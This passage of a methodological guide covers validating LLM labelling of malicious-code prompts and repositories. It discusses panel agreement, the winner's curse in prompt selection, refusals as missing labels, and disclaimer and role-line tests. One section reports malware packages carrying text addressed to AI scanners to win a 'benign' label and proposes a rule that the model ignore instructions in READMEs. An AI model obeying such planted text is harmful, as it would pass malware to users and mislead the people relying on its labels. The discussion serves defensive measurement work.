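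The two panels disagreed on only 72 of 3,031 prompts. The first panel labelled 25 of these as requests for code and the second as requests for knowledge, and the reverse was true of the other 47. Young and Moody conclude that the models are measuring "a real underlying construct" and not the quirks of a particular panel. This is a serious argument, because a label that depended on one model's quirks would probably have changed with the panel.

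The panels were less separate than Young and Moody say, however. They write that no model served on both, but their own lists show otherwise:

| Developer | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | None |
| NVIDIA | None | Nemotron-3-Super |
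| DeepSeek | None | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

Three of the five votes on each panel came from the same developers, because one model was on both panels and two others were related to models on the other panel. Both panels also received the same instructions and the same eight labelled examples. If an instruction or example was misleading, replacing the models would not have revealed it.

Even with entirely new models, high agreement could not rule out shared errors. Each of the 72 disagreements means that one panel was wrong, so the panels' average error rate was at least 1.2%. If their errors were independent, the rate would also be close to 1.2%. But if both panels gave the same wrong label to another 300 prompts, the average error rate would be about 11%, with no change in the number of disagreements or the kappa.

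Majority voting makes shared mistakes harder to see. On CySecBench, the collection with the most borderline prompts, the five models in the second panel agreed with each other at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66. The majority labels of the two panels agreed much more closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one or two of the five models make, but keeps those that three or more share. The two majorities could therefore agree because the labels were right or because most models in both panels made the same mistakes.

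Widespread error seems unlikely for this task because the answer is usually plain from a prompt's wording. The models judged whether a prompt asked for working software, which they labelled "CODE", or for information, which they labelled "KNOWLEDGE". They did not judge whether it was malicious. "Write a Python keylogger" belongs in the first category and "Explain how keyloggers work" in the second.

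The models also did more than look for verbs such as "write" or "develop". Young and Moody had selected the CySecBench prompts by searching for such wording, yet the first panel labelled 1,125 of the 1,820 prompts as requests for knowledge. This suggests that the models recognised a real distinction, although without human labels nobody can say how often they were wrong.

Neither panel had to decide whether any request was malicious, so their agreement was only about what each prompt asked for. One of the collections, Scam2Prompt, consists of 1,377 innocent-looking requests from developers that can lead a model to put scam links in its code. The second panel labelled 971 of them "CODE", and Young and Moody added these to a set of "executable malicious-code requests". The word "malicious" came from the purpose of the collection.

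Models agree much less when they have to make that sort of judgment. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on sorting queries into safe, dual-use and unsafe. On queries about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 14% dual-use and Gemma 3 labelled 59%. On violence and other plainly harmful topics, no model labelled more than 8% of queries safe. A repository with a vague README and an educational disclaimer is more like the first group of queries, so the kappa of 0.952 is a poor guide to how well models would agree about it.

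Young and Moody's other results show how little agreement can reveal about which models are right. In RedCode, one of the four lopsided collections with a Fleiss' kappa near zero, all five models chose "CODE" for 100 of the 160 prompts, and exactly one model disagreed on each of the other 60. Neither raw agreement nor kappa can show whether the dissenting models were wrong or had noticed something the other four missed.

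Nemotron-3-Super disagreed with the rest of the second panel more than any other model did. Removing it would have raised Fleiss' kappa across all the collections from 0.77 to 0.83. Young and Moody kept it because they think its disagreements point to borderline prompts. They were right to keep it, though for the simpler reason that without reference labels they could not know whether it was the worst model or the only one that avoided a shared mistake. A team that drops whichever model lowers kappa will tend to end up with models that make the same mistakes.

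Missing labels can also distort agreement. A content filter at the service that ran GPT-OSS-120B rejected 123 prompts, 115 of them from a single collection of openly harmful requests. Young and Moody left all 123 out of the panel's kappa, which therefore describes a set with somewhat fewer openly harmful requests. The rejections also affected the final labels, because they left four votes instead of five. Four votes can split evenly between two labels, and the panel reached no majority on four prompts. A README that advertises ransomware could trigger the same kind of filter, so a team should count rejections separately for flagged and unflagged repositories.

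Young and Moody propose a follow-up in which two people label 300 of the prompts. Most should be prompts on which every model agreed, since any errors the models share would be among those. A team labelling repositories can do the same by inspecting the code and downloads of 300 chosen at random from those that all its models labelled benign. If none is malicious, the malicious share of all such repositories is probably below 1%.

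## Controlling the effect of the prompt

Each score in the last two sections is for a model with one prompt. The same model may label repositories differently when a researcher rewords the question, and a researcher who tries many wordings may be tempted to report whichever scored best.

### A prompt compared with a codebook

A prompt works much like a codebook. Both define the labels and explain how to choose between them, and researchers revise prompts just as content analysts revise codebooks. But after each revision, the analyst has to retest people on repositories they haven't seen, which takes days of work, so a team may manage only four or five rounds. A model that starts each query afresh retains nothing from earlier queries, so a researcher can test 200 prompts on the same 400 repositories over a weekend.

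Kravets-Meinke and colleagues advise against pasting a codebook into a prompt unchanged, because models work better with a different structure. A typical prompt gives the model a role, the text, the task with its definitions, the form of the answer and perhaps some labelled examples. The categories and rules still have to match those given to the human coders. A team can therefore change the order or layout of a prompt freely, but an instruction such as "when unsure, choose malicious" changes what the label means. A team that adds such an instruction to the prompt should also add it to the codebook and have people relabel the reference set, so that the model's labels and the reference labels follow the same definition.

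### Choosing the best of 20 prompts

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts, and the model's true kappa with the reference set is 0.60 with every prompt. The team scores each prompt on about 180 repositories, half of them malicious, which gives kappa a standard error of 0.06. If the prompts' sampling errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score 0.71 on average by luck alone, enough to move the result from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

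In practice the errors overlap, because the model labels the same 180 repositories each time. If the sample happens to contain many easy repositories, every score rises, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. For errors with a correlation of r:

expected best kappa = true kappa + m × standard error × √(1 − r)

Here m is the average largest value among that many random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 prompts it is 1.87.

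| Prompts tried | Expected best kappa, independent errors | Expected best kappa, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

On new repositories, the winning prompt would score 0.60 on average.

Prompts usually differ in quality, so the highest-scoring prompt is probably better than average, though by less than its score suggests. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 for the true kappas and 0.06 for the independent measurement errors. Real differences then account for 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.06²), or a fifth, of the variance in the scores. The best of 20 prompts will score about 0.73, but only a fifth of its lead over the average is real, so its true kappa is about 0.63.

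In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. When the model selected versions using 16 questions, its final score on those 16 was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

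The effect can also make a useless revision look like an improvement. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, an instruction that was already good. After the revision, the model's accuracy on 16 questions appeared to rise by 12.5 points at sorting questions by type and by 14.1 points at sorting bank customers' requests. On the 600 other questions, its accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other.

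When Qwen3.5-4B started from a single sentence instead, it made real progress, nearly all of it in the first round. A team with a bare question like the one in the Riverside study may therefore gain a lot by adding definitions and rules, but much less from further rewording.

Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a team needs several hundred items to detect an improvement of a few points.

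Choosing between models has the same effect. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues recommend comparing 3 to 10 candidate models on the validation set and picking one from the results. This is sensible, but the chosen model's score on that set will tend to be too high. With ten equally good models, independent errors and a standard error of 0.06, it would on average score about 0.09 above its true kappa. The team needs further hand-labelled repositories to measure how good the model is.

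### Prompts with the same meaning

Rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy by more than chance would explain. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, ten of them formal and ten conversational. With each prompt, GPT-4o mini sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person or a number. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across the prompts. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so equally good prompts would have scored only between about 68% and 76%.

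The best and worst prompts were 26 points apart, a gap few researchers would have predicted, since both listed the same six labels. One told the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, while the other asked what kind of answer the asker would expect. Liu also found that prompts gave much steadier results when the model rated political claims for accuracy, so a team can't assume that results from another task will apply to repositories.

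Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of six prompt components by switching them on and off in every combination, which gave 64 prompts for each of their 14 political science tasks. They ran the prompts on seven open models. Adding explicit classification rules raised agreement with the human coders by about 3 percentage points on average. Giving the model a role added 1.3 points, and a formal definition of the topic added 0.6.

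The labels also varied most between prompts on the texts that human coders disagreed about. For GPT-OSS-20B, on the tasks where the coders agreed most, two randomly chosen prompts gave different labels to about 4% of the texts on which the coders were unanimous and about 17% of those on which they were split. Every model except Mistral 7B showed this pattern, out of seven tested, so a label that changes with the prompt's wording often indicates an ambiguous text or an unclear rule.

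These are small average effects, but a prompt can still change one particular estimate a lot. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion as against, in favour or neither. One prompt gave only the task, and three others added language about safety and fairness, described the model as a labelling function, or allowed it to reason before answering. By the human labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion. The models gave these estimates:

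| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety language | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

Changing the prompt moved Mistral's estimate by 16.8 points, from a clear minority to a majority. These models have only 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the shift may not carry over. All 12 estimates were also too low. Zephyr's varied by less than 5 points across the four prompts, which might have led a researcher to trust them, but they were about 40 points below the human figure. Comparing prompts can therefore reveal an unreliable estimate, but it can miss an error that every prompt produces.

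### Wrong conclusions from plausible prompts

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how often such choices change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models label the texts in 37 tasks from 21 datasets, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

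When cases with and without a real difference counted equally, the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses and the smallest models for about 50%. GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference in 26% of the cases where there was none, missed 32% of the real differences and reversed another 4%. Stronger models did better, so the rate for current ones may well be lower. But high accuracy did not rule out mistakes. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

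Baumann and colleagues also tested what a dishonest researcher could do by choosing both the model and the prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them. Some of the models were so small that a reviewer might object to their use. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the 94.4% figure to 69.7%.

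The researchers also report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the explained variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion. An invented example shows how this can be true alongside the other results, even though it seems to contradict them. Suppose a team compares 2,000 Python repositories with 2,000 JavaScript ones. In each language, 10% are malicious, and the model finds them all. With prompt A, it also wrongly flags 4% of the benign Python repositories and 1% of the benign JavaScript ones. With prompt B, these two rates are swapped.

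| | Python flagged | JavaScript flagged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10.0% | 10.0% | No difference |
| Prompt A | 13.6% | 10.9% | Python is worse (p ≈ 0.01) |
| Prompt B | 10.9% | 13.6% | JavaScript is worse (p ≈ 0.01) |

With either prompt, the model labels 98% of the repositories correctly, and its labels lead to one wrong conclusion. Knowing which prompt the team used therefore doesn't help predict *whether* the conclusion is wrong. But a researcher who wants to blame Python or JavaScript can choose the prompt that gives that result.

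Baumann and colleagues' regression measures the average effect of two features of a prompt, whether it contained labelled examples and how detailed it was. It doesn't measure the effect of picking a prompt after seeing the results. It also controls for the accuracy of the labels, so if a better prompt works by making the model more accurate, the regression attributes that benefit to accuracy rather than to the prompt. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variance, so unpredictable effects of wording on particular hypotheses could account for much of the rest.

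### What human labels can repair

Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using a small number of human labels. The simplest was to analyse only the human labels. With 100 human labels, this gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with at least 30% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%.

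They also tried two statistical corrections, the design-based supervised learning described earlier and confidence-driven inference. Both greatly reduced false positives, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed a much larger share of real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than uncorrected mixing. The corrections widen the confidence intervals to allow for the model's errors, so a small difference may no longer be significant.

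The comparison somewhat favours human labels because it treats the full set of them as correct, although coders who search zip archives for password stealers will miss some. The result still matters for a team that wants to compare programming languages or years. If the team can check 1,000 repositories by hand, it should analyse those on their own before assuming that 20,000 model labels will add anything.

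High agreement between the human coders did not predict a low risk of wrong conclusions. But Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which raised agreement to a perfect 1 on many tasks, so the data could not show much about how a task's difficulty for people affects the risk. A team should still measure agreement, but a high kappa between two people is not a reason to skip testing the model.

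### Fixing the configuration before the test

Before writing a prompt, the team should divide its hand-labelled repositories into a development set and a test set. If coders have labelled 600, for example, the team could develop the prompt on 200 and test it on the other 400, splitting every stratum in the same proportion. Each test repository then represents 1.5 times as many repositories in the collection as it did before the split. Repositories with near-identical READMEs should go into the same set, or the team will test the prompt on text already used to tune it. Any labelled examples in the prompt must also come from the development set.

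The team can try as many prompts as it likes on the development set. It should then write down the whole configuration and publish it, for instance in a time-stamped online registry, before running the test. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues list what other researchers need to repeat the work, including the exact model version, how and when the team used it, the full prompt and the settings. Baumann and colleagues add the criteria for choosing the configuration and a record of every combination tried.

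The configuration also includes the rule for reading answers. If a model replies "This is not malicious, so I would label it benign", a program that looks for the first label it recognises will record "malicious". Kotte's program read only the final line when the model had reasoned before answering, and otherwise used the last valid label. Either rule can be reasonable, but changing the rule after seeing the scores changes the configuration.

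The team should use the test set once. If the score is disappointing and the team rewrites the prompt, the 400 repositories become development items, and the team needs new ones for the next test. A team that lacks the resources for a new set should report both scores and explain what it changed between the two tests.

Readers can't tell from a single prompt what another would have shown, so the team should also choose several reasonable alternatives before the test and report all the results. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, propose deciding in advance how many prompts, repeated runs and models to use and how to combine their labels. In their demonstrations on business texts, changing the prompt wording or the model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

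Each alternative prompt should express the whole codebook in different words. A version that leaves out a rule measures something else, and its results would exaggerate the effect of wording. For a collection of 20,000 repositories, the report could be as short as this:

With the main prompt, the model flagged 10.0% of repositories and gave no usable label for 2.0%. With nine other wordings, chosen before the test, it flagged between 8.0% and 13.5%.

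If the team corrects each count with hand labels, as described earlier, the prompt's wording should matter much less. A strict prompt that flags 1,600 repositories and a loose one that flags 2,700 make different errors, but the correction allows for each prompt's errors, so both corrected totals should be close to the true number, apart from sampling error. The team still has to name its main prompt in advance, because it could otherwise pick the most convenient of the ten corrected totals.

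Another option is to label each item with several prompts and take the majority label. In Liu's experiment, doing this with ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% and made the results far more consistent. It also costs ten times as much as using one prompt, and it can't correct a mistake the model makes with most of the wordings. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that labelling by hand can be cheaper for small projects, once researchers count the time they spend on prompts and repeated trials.

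Refusals, like those in the study of malicious-code prompts, count as missing labels. Suppose the model flags 2,000 of 20,000 repositories as malicious and refuses to label another 400. If the team treats refusals as benign, it reports that 10% are malicious, and if it treats them as malicious, 12%. It should report both figures and have people label a random sample of the 400. Refusals can also vary between prompts, so the team should compare two prompts on all the repositories, not only those labeled under both.

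### Changing the role line and the disclaimer

The team can run some tests of a prompt without hand labels. It changes a detail that should not affect the labels, runs the model again and counts how many labels change. For repositories, the role and the disclaimer are good details to change first.

Masud and Faloutsos's prompt began "Say you are a security professional." This role might make the model quicker to see threats, or it might help the model recognise an ordinary teaching exercise. To check, the team can delete the line or replace it with "Say you are a software developer", without changing anything else. Nakamura and colleagues' average of 1.3 points suggests a small effect on agreement, but Kotte's safety language lowered one of Mistral's estimates by almost 7 points, so the effect is worth testing.

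The disclaimer matters more in the Riverside study, because every repository in the collection had one. GPT-3.5 may have treated it as evidence that the code was harmless, or as typical of malware. Deleting the disclaimers from all 22,200 repositories and rerunning the same prompt would show how much the count of 9,294 depended on them.

The draft codebook predicts what should happen in each test:

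| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Delete or replace the role line | No label changes |
| Delete "for educational purposes only" | No label changes |
| Add that sentence to READMEs without it | No label changes |
| Delete the details of a course and its virtual machine from a keylogger's README | "Benign" becomes "cannot tell" |

The last test checks whether the model ignores the README. A model that does would easily pass the other three tests, because nothing in the README could change its labels.

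Suppose the team deletes the disclaimer from 400 repositories and gets these results:

| | Malicious without the disclaimer | Another label without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious with the disclaimer | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Another label with it | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Total | 192 | 208 | 400 |

The share labelled malicious rises by 8 percentage points, from 40% to 48%, but 12% of the labels (48) have flipped. The team should report the flips in each direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the total. If 24 labels had flipped each way, the share would have stayed at 40% even though just as many labels had changed.

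The team also has to run the unchanged prompt twice, to see how many labels flip even when the prompt stays the same. If only 6 of the 400 do, the disclaimer probably caused most of the 48 flips. The team can also delete an unimportant sentence of similar length, in case the model reacts to any edit. If the sample is stratified, the team should weight the flips before estimating their number in the whole collection.

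A flip shows that the model's answer depends on something the codebook tells coders to ignore, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Coders can find out by inspecting the repositories that flipped. If many malicious ones became "benign" when the team added a disclaimer, an attacker could avoid the "malicious" label by adding the same disclaimer.

### Owners who want a particular label

The README is also part of the prompt, and the team doesn't write it. Content analysts usually study speeches or news reports whose writers don't know or care how a coder will label them, but the owner of a malicious repository would much prefer the label "benign". Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reported that some malicious packages have carried text addressed to AI scanners.

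A model that scored well on last year's repositories may therefore score worse on newer ones. Human coders also encounter disguised code, but someone who finds a note to an AI system in a README will usually become suspicious. The codebook should count such a note as a warning sign, and the team should send the repository to a person, whatever label the model gave it. The prompt should also tell the model to judge the README and not to follow any instructions in it, although this will not always work.

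Publishing the prompt could help attackers prepare for it. The risk is small for researchers who have already saved the READMEs they are studying, since nobody can change the saved copies. The risk is greater for a platform that removes repositories every day. Such a platform could share its prompt only with outside auditors and publish the error rates they find.

### When the model changes

A new model version is a new configuration, even if the prompt stays the same. Masud and Faloutsos named the exact version of GPT-3.5 they used. However, Kravets-Meinke and colleagues warn that companies often retire old versions without archiving them, so nobody can then repeat the labelling. They recommend open models, which researchers can download and keep.

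A team that has to use a company's model should save a few hundred READMEs and relabel them at regular intervals. If more labels change than between two runs on the same day, the model has probably changed, even if the company hasn't announced it. The team then has to measure precision and recall again. It can reuse the old test set if it keeps the prompt and adopts the new version whatever the score. If it rewrites the prompt to suit the new model, or chooses between versions by their scores, it needs new test items.

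In a long project, the team also needs to separate changes in the model from changes in the repositories. Suppose the old version of the model flagged 10% of the repositories published in 2025, and the new version flags 13% of those published in 2026. Before reporting a rise, the team should run the new version on the saved 2025 repositories. If it flags 13% of those as well, the apparent rise came from the change of model.
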